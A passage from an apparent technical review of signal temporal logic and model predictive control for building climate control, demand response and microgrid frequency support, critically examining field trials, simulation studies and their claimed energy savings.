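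A rule about holding a value can be simpler still. When a grid operator asks for lower consumption, the reduction has to last. Elsaadany and Almassalkhi (2024), in *Reach and hold flexibility characterization and trade-off analysis*, calculated how large a reduction a fleet of air conditioners can sustain for a given time. With $\Delta P_k$ as the drop below normal power, the optimizer makes $P^{\text{hold}}$ as large as possible subject to

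$$\Delta P_k \ge P^{\text{hold}} \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, T^{\text{hold}}$$

Elsaadany and Almassalkhi's controller decides what share of the air conditioners at each temperature gets a higher thermostat setting. The fleet's power reduction must stay at or above $P^{\text{hold}}$ throughout the hold period, which an STL user would write as $\mathbf{G}_{[1,T^{\text{hold}}]}(\Delta P \ge P^{\text{hold}})$. Each air conditioner is either on or off, but the problem is convex and has no binary variables because its unknowns are shares of the fleet, not individual machines. The exact problem becomes too large with fine temperature steps or long horizons, so they also give a faster approximation that may underestimate the available reduction but never exceeds what the modeled fleet can deliver. They compared the fleet model with a simulation of 1,000 separate units whose settings rose from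 20 to 22 °C, but did not test the method on real air conditioners.

The automatic translation starts to save real work on the remaining requirements, which are deadlines that the controller can meet at any of several moments and nested rules such as recovery within an hour of every dip.

### Savings in real buildings

Only about 4% of the papers on predictive and learning controllers for heating and cooling report field trials. Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed all 104 they could find, which describe 206 tests. MPC was the method in 183 of these, and reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error, in the rest. After discarding tests with unreliable methods, they had 53 left. Averages weighted by the length of the test came to:

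| | Energy saved | Cost saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Homes | 22% | 16% |
| Commercial buildings | 15% | 13% |

Individual energy savings ranged from −0.4% to 60.4%, so the averages hide a lot. Some of the trials with longer records or clearer baselines are:

| Trial | Length | Baseline | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two office floors, Berkeley | 31 days on, 27 off | Existing control in alternating weeks | 40% less energy |
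| Office, Hamburg | 3 months | Measured | 30% less heating energy |
| Office, Switzerland | 7 months | Simulation | 17% lower cost |
| Office, courthouse, hospital and high school, US | 108–170 days | Measured | −0.4 to 8.9% less energy |
| Shop with solar panels and battery, California | 1 year | Measured | 11.7% lower cost |

The size of the Berkeley saving depends heavily on the baseline. The old control kept the supply air at a constant 20 °C and a constant pressure, and generally never turned the rooftop units off, partly because some rooms contained computer equipment that had to stay cool. Most of the saving came from running the fans more slowly in mild weather. A better fixed schedule might have achieved some of it, although Blum and colleagues point out that the operators had too little information about the core of the building to design one easily. The team estimated the 40% saving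 by fitting daily energy use to outdoor temperature, separately for days with and without MPC, and comparing the two curves. Comfort was about the same with and without MPC.

Freund and Schmitz (2021) ran the Hamburg trial in a large government office and measured the baseline rather than simulating it. *Model Predictive Climate Control of a Swiss Office Building* (Sturzenegger, Gyalistras and colleagues, 2016) describes the Swiss trial, which took place in a fully occupied building. The controller ran reliably and kept people comfortable, but the 17% saving was simulated. The smallest savings in the table come from a commercial MPC product and are perhaps closest to what an ordinary customer would get.

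All of these trials compare MPC with the simpler controls that buildings already have. If an STL controller outperforms a thermostat by 15%, that is therefore about as much evidence in its favour as conventional MPC already has, and less if the result comes from simulation.

Conventional MPC has also kept a hard safety limit in real operation. Khabbazi and colleagues list a trial in an all-electric house in Indiana where the controller kept the whole home's current below 100 A for the full 31 days. In STL, this requirement would be an "always" formula with a single linear predicate, which would become the same inequality.

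### Batteries, solar power and price signals

Of the sites in the review, the California shop is the closest to a microgrid. It is a gas station convenience store with refrigerators, freezers, rooftop air conditioning, solar panels and a battery. Over a year, the controller reduced peak demand by 34%, in addition to the 11.7% cost saving.

*Prime Time for Model-Predictive Control* (Pritoni, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports on four projects in California that tested how well MPC responds to changing electricity prices. One covered six small commercial buildings, including a public library with two rooftop units. The controller heated the library before dawn, when power was cheap, and heated it less during the morning peak. Across the six sites, it reduced the load by about 30% in six-hour periods of high prices and cut energy costs by about 10%.

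Another project involved a university cooling plant with a 5-megawatt solar array and a tank holding 2 million gallons of chilled water. Compared with manual operation, which used the tank only cautiously, the controller cut the load during expensive hours by about 80% and costs by about 10%. These figures are preliminary, and the prices in all four projects were fictitious, so the results show that MPC can shift demand but not that anyone's bill fell by this much.

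### How trials overstate savings

Khabbazi and colleagues judged that 71% of the papers they reviewed used methods that may give unreliable estimates of savings. One such method is to compare the measured energy use of the new controller with the simulated energy use of the old one. The savings are typically 10 to 20%, and a building model can easily be wrong by that much. Researchers also have to tune the model by hand and could make the old controller look worse, even unintentionally. Reported savings were higher on average in tests with simulated baselines, but there were too few such tests for a statistical comparison.

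(A study that simulates both controllers avoids the mismatch between model and reality, but its authors still choose and tune the baseline. Most readers can't tell how hard they tried.)

Controlling only part of a building inflates savings in a different way. If the controller lets one room cool down, heat flows in from the neighboring rooms, whose heaters then work harder. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* works through a simulated example with a controller in a quarter of a building during a five-day cold spell:

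| | Old control | New control | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled quarter | $10.17 | $8.34 | $1.83 |
| Rest of the building | $30.49 | $31.70 | −$1.21 |
| Whole building | $40.66 | $40.04 | $0.62 |

The building as a whole saved 1.5%, although measuring only the controlled quarter would show a saving of 18%. When energy prices change slowly, the ratio of this error to the true saving is $\alpha_{12}/\alpha_{10}$, where $\alpha_{12}$ is the rate of heat transfer per degree between the controlled zone and its neighbor, and $\alpha_{10}$ is the rate between the controlled zone and the outdoors. In the example these are 90 and 45 W/°C, so the error is about twice the true saving. For a room with no outside walls, $\alpha_{10}$ is zero and none of the apparent saving is real.

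Using field data, Khabbazi and colleagues found that average energy savings in commercial buildings were 27% when the controller ran only part of the building and 13% when it ran all of it, a statistically significant difference. In homes the difference was small, 25% against 23%.

Short trials can overstate a controller's savings because of heat stored in walls and floors. Suppose a building needs 50 kWh of heating a day and its structure holds 10 kWh for every degree. A controller that lets the structure cool by one degree needs 10 kWh less heating during the trial, but the old controller has to replace that heat afterwards. This looks like a 10% saving in a two-day trial and less than 1% in a 30-day trial. Tests of homes that lasted less than a week reported average cost savings of 57%, against 22% for longer ones. Khabbazi and colleagues suspect that stored heat explains the gap, and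 recommend trials of at least a week and preferably a month or more.

Very few papers tell the reader how uncertain their estimates are. Only 9% gave confidence intervals for energy or cost savings.

### Why few buildings use it

The hardware is often cheap. For the Swiss office, Sturzenegger and colleagues put the additional sensors and blind actuators at 3,000 to 6,000 Swiss francs, and weather forecasts at 100 to 600 francs a year. But they concluded that, with the tools of the time, the initial investment was probably too high to justify on operating savings alone. A trial in a small commercial building in New York State produced a more favorable estimate, with $975 of equipment paying for itself in 13 months of heating, but it lasted 13 days and covered only part of the building.

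Labor is the larger item. Blum and colleagues estimated how many person-days their Berkeley controller took:

| Task | Person-days |
| --- | --- |
| Preparation, including data collection and new sensors | 70 |
| Models and forecasts | 79 |
| Controller software | 30 |
| Deployment, including maintenance and work with building staff | 60 |

The total is 239, for a team doing this mostly for the first time. Another group needed 190 engineer-days in a house, 40 of which would recur with every new installation.

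A better specification language would help with very little of this work. Writing constraints isn't a separate item in the Berkeley list. The software there already generated the optimization problem from a model and a list of constraints, and Blum and colleagues found it easy to add a constraint or change it from hard to soft. If STL halved the software work, which seems generous, it would save 15 days out of 239, or about 6%.

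Much of the remaining effort went into data. Some outdoor temperature sensors in Berkeley were wrong by 4 or 5 °C. When the database server failed, the controller was down until the next day. A watchdog program in the building's management system detected that new set points had stopped arriving and switched back to the old controls. STL expresses this kind of timed safety rule well, but simple logic outside the optimizer was enough to enforce it.

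Pritoni and colleagues report similar trouble in their projects. Designing and developing the controller took weeks to months per site, and it often needed continuous attention from highly trained researchers, a problem they call "PhD-in-the-loop". Their proposed remedies include ready-made models for common types of building, standard names for sensors and equipment, more reliable data links, and generative AI to help with configuration, but not a new language for constraints.

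They also mention that building operators are wary of handing over control, and that nobody has clearly settled who is responsible when an automated controller fails. A formal specification may have more to offer here. An owner and a supplier could agree on a formula for acceptable temperatures and recovery times, and software could check the building's records against it. Maler and Ničković introduced STL for this kind of checking, which works just as well with a conventional controller.

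## Buildings: comfort control and demand response

Researchers have apparently published no trial of an STL controller in an occupied building. They have tried STL on computer models of a library, a power grid, air-conditioned homes, a hospital's hot water supply and a neighborhood. These studies can show whether a formula leads to different decisions from handwritten constraints, but not how much energy a real building would save.

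### A comfort limit that follows occupancy

Raman and colleagues modeled the Bancroft Library at the University of California, Berkeley. Their model works like an electrical circuit with temperatures in place of voltages. Each room and each wall stores heat, and thermal resistances determine how fast heat flows between them. For one room at temperature $T$,

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = \sum_j \frac{T_j - T}{R_j} + \dot m\,c_a\,(T_s - T) + Q$$

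Here $C$ is the room's heat capacity, $T_j$ is the temperature on the other side of resistance $R_j$, and $Q$ is heat from the sun, people and equipment. The middle term describes ventilation, where $\dot m$ is the flow of supply air, $T_s$ its temperature and $c_a$ its specific heat. Raman and colleagues fitted the model to historical data. The library's supply air stays at a constant temperature, so the controller chooses only the airflow.

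(The equation multiplies the airflow by the room temperature, so it needs a linear approximation before it fits into a mixed-integer linear program. This has nothing to do with STL.)

The controller plans 24 half-hour steps ahead and keeps the total airflow as small as possible, as a stand-in for the cost of energy. The formula is

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,24]}\big((occ > 0) \Rightarrow (T > T^{\text{comf}})\big)$$

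where $occ$ is 1 when the room is occupied and 0 when it isn't.

Because the schedule is known in advance, the formula only sets a lower limit at the occupied steps. If people use the room from step 4 to step 20, it reduces to 17 ordinary inequalities, which need no binary variables when the model is linear.

Raman and colleagues used their robustness encoding anyway, which creates binary variables for every operator. Its published rules give two binary variables for the "or" in each of the 25 implications and 25 for the "always", for a total of 75.

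The extra variables did not make the controller too slow. The software took 4.1 seconds to build the optimization problem and 0.15 seconds to solve it. Because it can reuse the same structure at every step, it only has to repeat the 0.15-second solution step, well within the half hour the controller has.

Raman and colleagues did not compare this controller with ordinary MPC. The two could have differed only in solving time, because both would allow the same plans. *Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints* (2017) also assumes a known occupancy schedule for its simulated room, although it adds random disturbances.

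The controller could choose between leaving a room empty and keeping it warm only if it could influence occupancy, for example by assigning meetings to rooms. But those assignments would be yes/no decisions with or without temporal logic.

Temporal logic may be more useful for detecting occupancy. *Temporal Logic Inference for Hybrid System Observation with Spatial and Temporal Uncertainties* (2020) uses it to tell whether one person or two have entered an empty room, in a simulation of a smart-building testbed. The air conditioning blows harder when the room reaches certain temperatures, so the room settles at almost the same temperature in both cases. A formula describing how the temperature changes before it settles can distinguish the two cases, which a simple threshold on the final temperature would not do.

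### Comfort rules with time to recover

The picture changes when a comfort rule allows time for recovery. *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Nested Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) has an example with one heated zone and one reading per minute:

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,10]}\,\mathbf{F}_{[0,5]}\,(20 \le T \le 25)$$

At each of the first eleven readings, the zone must be between 20 and 25 °C then or within the next five minutes, so it can be outside this band for at most five readings in a row. A controller would have to decide which readings to keep inside the band, which takes one binary variable for each of the 16 readings.

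However, the study's algorithm only monitors the zone. Each minute, it checks whether any heater setting could still satisfy the formula, given the current temperature. In one of two simulated runs, no setting could do so at minute 13, so the algorithm could report an unavoidable violation before the deadline had passed. An ordinary alarm with a five-minute delay would go off only once it was too late. This seems like a good use of a model and a formula, and the building's owner can keep the existing controller.

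The number of rooms in a large building also makes optimization difficult. *Controller Synthesis of Collaborative Signal Temporal Logic Tasks for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) avoids optimization. It simulates a circular building with 1,000 rooms, each with its own feedback law, a fixed expression that calculates the control input from measured temperatures. The law keeps the room's robustness inside a region that changes over time, and the choice of region ensures that the formula holds. This takes very little computation because it doesn't use a solver. But the law isn't designed to find the cheapest way to satisfy the formula, and finding it is the main reason to use MPC in a building.

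### Buildings that help regulate the grid

Grid operators pay for regulation, the small, fast changes in generation or consumption that keep supply and demand balanced. Buildings can provide some of it by briefly changing how much power they use. *Frequency Analysis of Solar PV Power to Enable Optimal Building Load Control* (2020) cites an estimate that the supply fans in US commercial buildings could cover about 70% of the country's regulation needs at the time.

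The second case study by Raman and colleagues concerns this kind of service. They adapted a grid model from earlier work on regulation by commercial buildings. The model divides the grid into areas, each with its own generators and with power lines to its neighbors. In each area, the conventional control system watches a single number called the area control error:

$$ACE = \Delta P^{\text{tie}} + \beta\,\Delta f$$

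$\Delta P^{\text{tie}}$ is how much more power the area exports than scheduled, and $\Delta f$ is how far the frequency is above its normal value. The constant $\beta$ measures how strongly the area's generation and demand respond to a change in frequency.

Suppose there are two equal areas with $\beta = 20$, and demand in area 2 rises by 0.04, or 4% of the area's rated power. The frequency falls, generators in both areas respond, and the frequency settles 0.001 (0.1%) too low. Area 1 now exports an extra 0.02 to area 2. The errors are

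$$ACE_1 = 0.02 - 20 \times 0.001 = 0 \qquad ACE_2 = -0.02 - 20 \times 0.001 = -0.04$$

The area control error shows where the shortage is and how large it is, even though the frequency has fallen everywhere. The conventional system adds up this error over time and adjusts the area's generators until the error is zero.

Raman and colleagues left that system in place and added a predictive controller for the regulation service. The rule is that whenever the error in an area is 0.01 or more in either direction, it must fall below 0.01 within $\tau$ seconds:

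$$\mathbf{G}\big(\neg(|ACE| < 0.01) \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,\tau]}(|ACE| < 0.01)\big)$$

The "if" part is unnecessary. If the error is already small, "eventually within $\tau$ seconds" holds immediately, because the interval includes the present. The rule is therefore the same as $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}_{[0,\tau]}(|ACE| < 0.01)$.

Unlike the library's comfort rule, this one does need binary variables. The controller has to choose when the error will be small, and nothing fixes that moment in advance. By hand, an engineer would use one binary variable $z_k$ per area and time step, with $M$ again a large constant:

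$$-0.01 - M(1 - z_k) \le ACE_k \le 0.01 + M(1 - z_k)$$

With one-second steps and a five-second deadline, the added constraint would be $z_k + z_{k+1} + \dots + z_{k+5} \ge 1$ for every $k$. Raman and colleagues wrote the remaining limits, a range for the regulation power and a maximum change per step, as ordinary inequalities.

The simulation compared two versions of the STL controller, one with a deadline of 5 seconds and one with a deadline of 10. Both met their deadlines, which shows that the encoding works, but the simulation did not include a controller without STL.

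The MPC controller in the earlier study that supplied the grid model was an obvious candidate for comparison. It minimizes the area control error, whereas the STL version, also MPC, minimizes the amount of regulation power and only requires the error to become small enough within a set time. The STL version would probably use less regulation power, since an error of 0.009 is already small enough. But this saving would come from tolerating small errors, which an engineer can also allow with plain limits.

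For example, suppose the forecast contains a jump in demand at step 0. The engineer could require

$$-0.01 \le ACE_k \le 0.01 \quad \text{for every } k \ge \tau$$

which needs no binary variables. This is stricter than the formula, because the error must also stay small after the deadline. I suspect most grid operators would prefer that.

### Air conditioners that follow the sun

Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory wanted homes to use solar power on site, so that less of it reaches the grid and batteries can be smaller. *Signal Temporal Logic Control for Residential HVAC Systems* (2020) pursues this by controlling on/off air conditioners. The formula allows the indoor temperature to leave the comfort band for a short, preset time, so the units can run longer when solar power is in surplus. In simulation, the units' power consumption followed solar output more closely. The abstract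 attributes the extra solar use to the relaxed temperature limits.

A small example shows how far that explanation goes. An air conditioner draws 3 kW. In each ten-minute step, the house cools by 0.4 °C if the unit is on and warms by 0.2 °C if it is off. The house starts at 23 °C and must never exceed 24 °C. For the next two hours there are 3 kW of surplus solar power, and the objective is to use as much of it as possible. If the unit is on for $n$ of the 12 steps, the final temperature is

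$$23 - 0.4\,n + 0.2\,(12 - n) = 25.4 - 0.6\,n$$

The best plans under three comfort rules are:

| Comfort rule | Steps on | Solar energy used | Final temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never below 22 °C | 5 | 2.5 kWh | 22.4 °C |
| Down to 21 °C, but back to 22 °C within 30 minutes | 6 | 3.0 kWh | 21.8 °C |
| Never below 21 °C | 7 | 3.5 kWh | 21.2 °C |

The house uses 20% more solar energy under the timed rule than under the narrow band. A seventh step would break the rule, because the house would then need 40 minutes to warm back up to 22 °C. The wider band has no such restriction, lets the house use the most solar energy, and needs only one ordinary inequality per step.

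This order holds whatever the numbers are, because every plan that satisfies the narrow band also satisfies the timed rule, and every plan that satisfies the timed rule also satisfies the wide band. With the same model, horizon and objective, the best plan under the timed rule can't follow solar output better than the best plan under the wide band. All of the gain comes from the looser temperature limit, and the time limit reduces that gain to protect the occupants from long periods of cold air.

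That may well be a good trade, but it doesn't require STL. Let $o_k$ be 1 if the house may be below 22 °C at step $k$:

$$T_k \ge 22 - o_k, \qquad o_k + o_{k+1} + o_{k+2} + o_{k+3} \le 3, \qquad o_k \in \{0,1\}$$

An on/off air conditioner already needs one binary variable per step, so the problem is a mixed-integer program even with a fixed comfort band.

The abstract presents timed excursions as something that traditional MPC lacks, which suggests that the baseline controller had to stay inside the band. The Oak Ridge group's conventional controllers worked that way. *Frequency Analysis of Solar PV Power to Enable Optimal Building Load Control*, from the same year, describes one that minimizes the gap between solar output and total consumption while keeping temperatures within assigned bounds. Isolating the effect of the logic would require a baseline with either a wider band or a penalty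 for leaving the narrow one.

The fixed band also left less room for improvement than one might expect. *Model Predictive Control of Building On/Off HVAC Systems to Compensate Fluctuations* (2018) had already reported good tracking in simulation without harming comfort, provided that enough air conditioners took part. The group's measurements of a 13 kW solar array over a year also suggest that short excursions outside the band can do little, because about 98% of the energy was in variations slower than about 15 minutes, mainly the daily rise and fall of the sun. Letting a house get slightly too cold for a few minutes can help offset the effect of a passing cloud but can't move the midday peak to the evening.

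The laboratory later used MPC in field tests. The project's final report, *Dynamic Building Load Control to Facilitate High Penetration of Solar Photovoltaic Generation* (Kuruganti, Olama and colleagues, 2021), describes tests in six zones in which an MPC controller followed a solar power signal. As far as reviews show, the rest of the field has not moved toward temporal logic either. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) names rule-based control and MPC as the traditional ways to supervise heating and cooling, and data-driven control as the new one.

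### Hot water for dialysis

A hospital has stronger reasons than a home to want a guarantee. Dialysis needs a continuous supply of water at about body temperature. Miyashita, Susuki and Ishigame (2022), in *Koopman-Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Temperature Regulation*, simulated a supply system based on a hospital in Japan, with a heat pump, two pipes and a storage tank. They set two requirements:

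$$\mathbf{G}_{[420,\,\text{end}]}\,(y \ge 40)$$
$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,\,\text{end}]}\big((0.001 < u < 0.01) \vee (21.2 \le u \le 26.5)\big)$$

The first requires the water temperature $y$ at the tank's outlet to be at least 40 °C from 420 seconds onward, which allows for some cooling on the way to the patient. The second requires the heat pump, whose power is $u$ kilowatts, to be either off, written as 1 to 10 watts, or running at 80 to 100% of its rated power.

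Neither formula contains a choice about timing. The controller works in one-minute steps, so the first formula is a lower limit from step 7 onward. The second contains an "or" because the heat pump must be either off or above a minimum power. A handwritten version needs one binary variable per step for this, or 10 over the ten-step horizon. The standard binary encoding of STL creates one binary variable for each of the five predicates at each step, or about 50.

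The heating equations contain squares and cubes of the temperatures, so Miyashita and colleagues used a Koopman model, an approach that Susuki's group later built into Koopman temporal logic. Miyashita's model tracks 16 quantities: the six temperatures and ten of their squares, cubes and products. The team estimated its coefficients from 10,000 simulated one-minute transitions.

Starting with everything at 15 °C, the controller heated the water to 40 °C in time and kept it between 40 and 45 °C until the simulation ended at 20 minutes. It did so almost entirely because of the constraint. The objective adds the squared temperature error to ten times the squared power. Water that is 25 °C too cold for the whole ten-minute horizon adds 10 × 25² = 6,250 to the objective, while a single minute of heating adds at least 10 × 21.2², or about 4,500. One minute of heating removes only a small part of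 the error, and two minutes add more than the error itself, so without the 40 °C requirement the controller would minimize the objective by leaving the pump off. A 40 °C limit written by hand, without signal temporal logic, would also have made it turn the pump on.

Miyashita and colleagues also tested how early they could set the deadline:

| Starting temperature | Earliest feasible deadline |
| --- | --- |
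| 5 °C | 540 s |
| 10 °C | 480 s |
| 15 °C | 420 s |
| 20 °C | 360 s |
| 25 °C | 300 s |
| 30 or 35 °C | 240 s (the earliest they tried) |

Each additional 5 °C at the start saves a minute. According to the paper, this mostly reflects how fast the heat pump can warm the water. Such limits are useful to know before promising a hospital a restart time, but the solver would give the same ones with handwritten constraints.

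The only baseline was an MPC controller with the same STL formulas and a simpler linear model. Starting from 15 °C, the two performed almost identically, except that their heat pumps switched on and off at different times. Miyashita and colleagues conclude that the Koopman model works from a wider range of starting temperatures. In their earlier work, the solver often failed to find a solution with the linear model when the system was far from its normal operating point. However, their table of feasible deadlines covers only the Koopman version. The study therefore provides some evidence that the Koopman model is better than the linear one, but it can't show whether STL helps, because both controllers used it. The simulation was also an easy test, with a constant outdoor temperature of 10 °C and the same heating equations that had generated the data for the Koopman model.

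### Electricity prices for a neighborhood

An operator can manage demand by changing the price of electricity, without directly controlling anyone's equipment. In *SpaTeL*, Haghighi, Jones and colleagues (2015) simulated a neighborhood with one commercial quarter and three residential quarters, and put a charging station for electric cars in each residential quarter. In the simulation, appliances switch on at random, less often when the price is high, and run for a random length of time.

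SpaTeL extends STL so that formulas can also refer to places. It divides a map into four quadrants, each quadrant into four smaller ones, and so on, and a formula can set limits for any of them. Kinugawa and Ushio translate a similar logic into a mixed-integer program and demonstrate it on room heating. Haghighi and colleagues simulate many 18-hour runs and check each one against the formula. They don't need binary variables because the formula isn't a constraint in an optimization problem.

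Their first formula sets upper limits of 300 for each quarter and 200 for each quadrant within it. It also requires a minimum level of consumption in the residential areas after six hours. The probability of meeting all this depends heavily on the residential prices:

| Day price | Night price | Probability of satisfying the formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 5 | 94–95% |
| 3.3 | 4.7 | 69–72% |
| 4 | 4 | 2–4% |

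There is a catch in the formula. Haghighi and colleagues describe the requirement in a sentence that starts with "always" and ends with "at least once per hour", and a reader could easily take 300 as a permanent limit and 200 as one to meet once an hour. In the formula, both limits are inside the "eventually":

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,18)}\,\mathbf{F}_{[0,1)}\,(\text{every quarter} \le 300 \ \wedge\ \text{every quadrant} \le 200)$$

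A quarter could therefore be far above 300 for most of every hour and still satisfy the formula. If 300 were a transformer's capacity, that would be a serious mistake, and proving that the system satisfies the formula would not uncover it. A handwritten constraint can contain the same mistake, but the temporal operators are so compact that a misplaced bracket is easy to overlook.

In a second experiment, a search algorithm chose the prices, using a new formula. The formula consists of upper and lower limits for different areas at different hours, joined by "and" and "always", so it amounts to a schedule of ordinary limits. The algorithm tried many combinations of prices, simulated each one a set number of times and kept the one with the highest average robustness. The resulting prices satisfied the formula 43% of the time with one simulation per combination, 75% with 10, 73% with 20 and 90%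 with 50.

Even the best prices therefore fail in about one run out of ten. One reason may be that the search maximizes the average margin rather than the probability of success, so a few runs with very large margins can make up for one that violates a limit. The prices are also fixed in advance, whereas an MPC controller would respond to what happens during the day. Haghighi and colleagues did not compare the prices with those from a conventional method. For a timetable of limits, that method could be the same search with a handwritten score, such as the number of simulated runs that violate a limit.

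## Microgrids: frequency, voltage and power scheduling

Time limits in a power grid often come from its equipment, whereas in a building someone has to decide how long a room may stay cold. A protection relay disconnects a generator, line or load when a measurement suggests danger, and many relays react to how long a deviation lasts as well as how large it is. *Model predictive control for voltage restoration in microgrids using temporal logic specifications* (Taousser, Olama and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a relay that trips only after the frequency has stayed too low for a few cycles of the alternating current. Grid codes contain similar rules, including how long equipment must stay connected during a voltage dip.

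Microgrids run into these limits more easily than large grids. When demand exceeds generation, the generators supply the difference from their rotational energy, so they slow down and the frequency falls. A microgrid has few generators, so its frequency falls quickly. Most wind turbines, solar panels and batteries connect through power electronics and slow the fall only if programmed to. *Synthesizing Distributed Energy Resources in Microgrids with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhang, Olama and colleagues, 2018) points out that a relay may then disconnect equipment even though the grid had enough capacity to recover.

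### Avoiding a relay trip

One requirement that Zhang and colleagues cite is that a generator's speed should not be off by more than 1.5 Hz for 0.1 seconds. If $\Delta f$ is the deviation, a relay that enforces this trips when

$$\mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,0.1]}(|\Delta f| \ge 1.5)$$

In words, at some moment a period of 0.1 seconds begins during which the deviation never drops below 1.5 Hz. The controller has to prevent this, so its own requirement is the negation of that formula:

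$$\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}_{[0,0.1]}(|\Delta f| < 1.5)$$

With a reading every 0.02 seconds, at least one of any six consecutive readings must be inside the limit. (This assumes that the relay's timer restarts as soon as the deviation drops below 1.5 Hz.)

This has the same "always eventually" form as the recovery rule for the cold room. The form is correct for the relay, because a single good reading resets it, but it was a defect in the cold-room rule, which a single warm reading could satisfy.

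The formula needs binary variables because the controller can choose which readings to keep inside the limit, even when the time of the fault is known. An engineer who doesn't need that choice can instead require the deviation to stay below 1.5 Hz from 0.1 seconds after the fault onward. This constraint also prevents the trip, needs only ordinary inequalities, and rules out a frequency that repeatedly crosses the limit.

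### Wind turbines that support a diesel generator

Zhang and colleagues simulated a sudden 0.7 MW shortfall in a microgrid with a 2 MW diesel generator and two 1 MW wind turbines. The controller could only switch each turbine's support mode on or off.

Their frequency model starts from the balance of power at the diesel generator:

$$2H\,\frac{d\Delta f}{dt} = f_0\,(\Delta P_m - \Delta P_d + \Delta P_w)$$

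Here $H = 4$ seconds measures the generator's inertia and $f_0$ is the normal frequency, 60 Hz. $\Delta P_m$ is the extra power from the diesel engine, $\Delta P_d$ is the shortfall, and $\Delta P_w$ is the extra power from the turbines, all as fractions of the generator's 5 MVA base rating. Two more equations describe the delays in the engine and its fuel valve.

The shortfall is 0.7/5 = 0.14, so the frequency falls at 60 × 0.14/8 = 1.05 Hz per second before the engine or the turbines react.

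Zhang and colleagues reduced a detailed model of one turbine from ten state variables to rotor speed alone, because the electrical parts settle much faster than the rotor. With their coefficients, switching on the support mode adds about 0.13 MW per turbine at once. The turbine takes this energy from its rotation, so it slows down, and the boost shrinks to about 0.10 MW after one second and to almost nothing in the long run. If the controller switches the support off after one second, the turbine produces about 0.03 MW less than before the disturbance until it regains its speed, so switching off too early can cause a second dip.

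The frequency must never deviate by more than 0.5 Hz. In addition, whenever the deviation reaches 0.45 Hz, it must return to 0.45 Hz or less within one second and stay there:

$$\mathbf{G}\big((|\Delta f| \ge 0.45) \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,1]}\,\mathbf{G}(|\Delta f| \le 0.45)\big)$$

The optimizer plans four seconds ahead in steps of 0.02 seconds. It minimizes a weighted sum of the number of steps with support and the number of starts, with each start given ten times the weight of a step. The turbines' speed also has a limit. The on/off decisions take 400 binary variables (two turbines, 200 steps), so the problem would be a mixed-integer program even without temporal logic. Zhang and colleagues translated the formula with BluSTL, a toolbox that automates Raman and colleagues' encoding.

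The method is called MPC, but it works more like an emergency plan. Before a disturbance occurs, the controller computes a schedule for the worst one expected and updates it as operating conditions change. When the frequency crosses a threshold, a local clock starts and the turbines follow the stored schedule, which is not corrected while it runs.

The first of three schedules was computed with only the 0.5 Hz limit, the second added the formula, and the third tightened the formula's threshold from 0.45 to 0.435 Hz. Each change made the turbines provide support for longer. In the simplified model, every schedule met its requirements. In a detailed nonlinear simulation, the second schedule violated the formula because small errors in the turbines' predicted power pushed the frequency over the threshold. The third schedule met the original 0.45 Hz requirement.

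The second schedule's failure is probably the study's most useful result. An optimizer that minimizes effort tends to end up right at the limit, where small errors can cause a violation. The power converter of Hirose and colleagues also violated its formula when they left out a margin for model error. Zhang and colleagues' margin of 0.015 Hz fits one disturbance and one operating point, and they left a systematic way of choosing it to future work.

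The formula also turns out to be close to a fixed bound. Let $t_1$ be the first time at which the deviation reaches 0.45 Hz. The formula requires the frequency to be back within one second of $t_1$ and to stay back, so it is equivalent to

$$|\Delta f(t)| \le 0.45 \quad \text{for all } t \ge t_1 + 1$$

If $t_1$ is known, this is a list of ordinary inequalities. Here $t_1$ depends on the turbines, so it isn't known exactly. If the frequency falls by 1.05 Hz per second, the deviation takes at least 0.43 seconds to reach 0.45 Hz. With both turbines on from the start, the shortfall is only 0.44 MW and the frequency falls by 0.66 Hz per second, so the deviation takes at least 0.68 seconds. The controller can therefore delay its own deadline by about a quarter of a second.

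An engineer who ignores this can require at most 0.45 Hz from 1.42 seconds after the disturbance. Any schedule that meets this bound also satisfies the formula, but meeting it may take slightly more turbine support than the formula requires. She could avoid the excess by solving the problem once for each possible crossing time and keeping the schedule that uses the least support. Zhang and colleagues tried neither method, and their baseline had no timing rule, so their comparison measures how much turbine support the rule adds but not whether the rule needs temporal logic.

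The schedule runs from the moment the disturbance is detected, so nobody needs to know in advance when it will occur. A handwritten bound can be timed the same way.

The inner "always" has no time limit, so the frequency must never leave the band again after it first recovers. A second fault a week later would violate the formula even if the microgrid recovered in half a second. This does not matter in a four-second plan, but a permanent specification would need a different formula, such as the relay rule above.

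A permanent specification is also more useful for monitoring, because the start time of a problem is unknown. *Formal Online Resiliency Monitoring in Microgrids* (Beg, Yadav and colleagues, 2020) uses metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL, to monitor a running microgrid for the effects of physical faults, false data and denial-of-service attacks.

### Storage after a short circuit

The study by Zhang and colleagues builds partly on earlier work at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. *Energy Storage Controller Synthesis for Power Systems With Temporal Logic Specifications* (Xu, Julius and Chow, 2017) simulates two generators, rated at 82 and 160 MVA, connected to a much larger grid, with an energy storage unit near each. A short circuit occurs on a power line, and the protection system clears it after 0.19 to 0.2 seconds. Without storage, the generators fall out of step with each other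 soon afterwards.

The paper motivates timed rules with the example that the frequency should be within 0.2 Hz of 60 Hz two seconds after a fault is cleared, and within 0.02 Hz after 20 seconds. The rule in the simulation is a little different. With $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ as the deviations of the two generators' speeds in radians per second, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ as their rotor angles relative to the large grid, it is

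$$\mathbf{G}(\omega_1 \le 10 \wedge \omega_2 \le 10)\ \wedge\ \mathbf{G}_{[2,T]}\big(|\omega_1| \le 2 \wedge |\omega_2| \le 2 \wedge |\delta_1| \le \tfrac{\pi}{2} \wedge |\delta_2| \le \tfrac{\pi}{2}\big)$$

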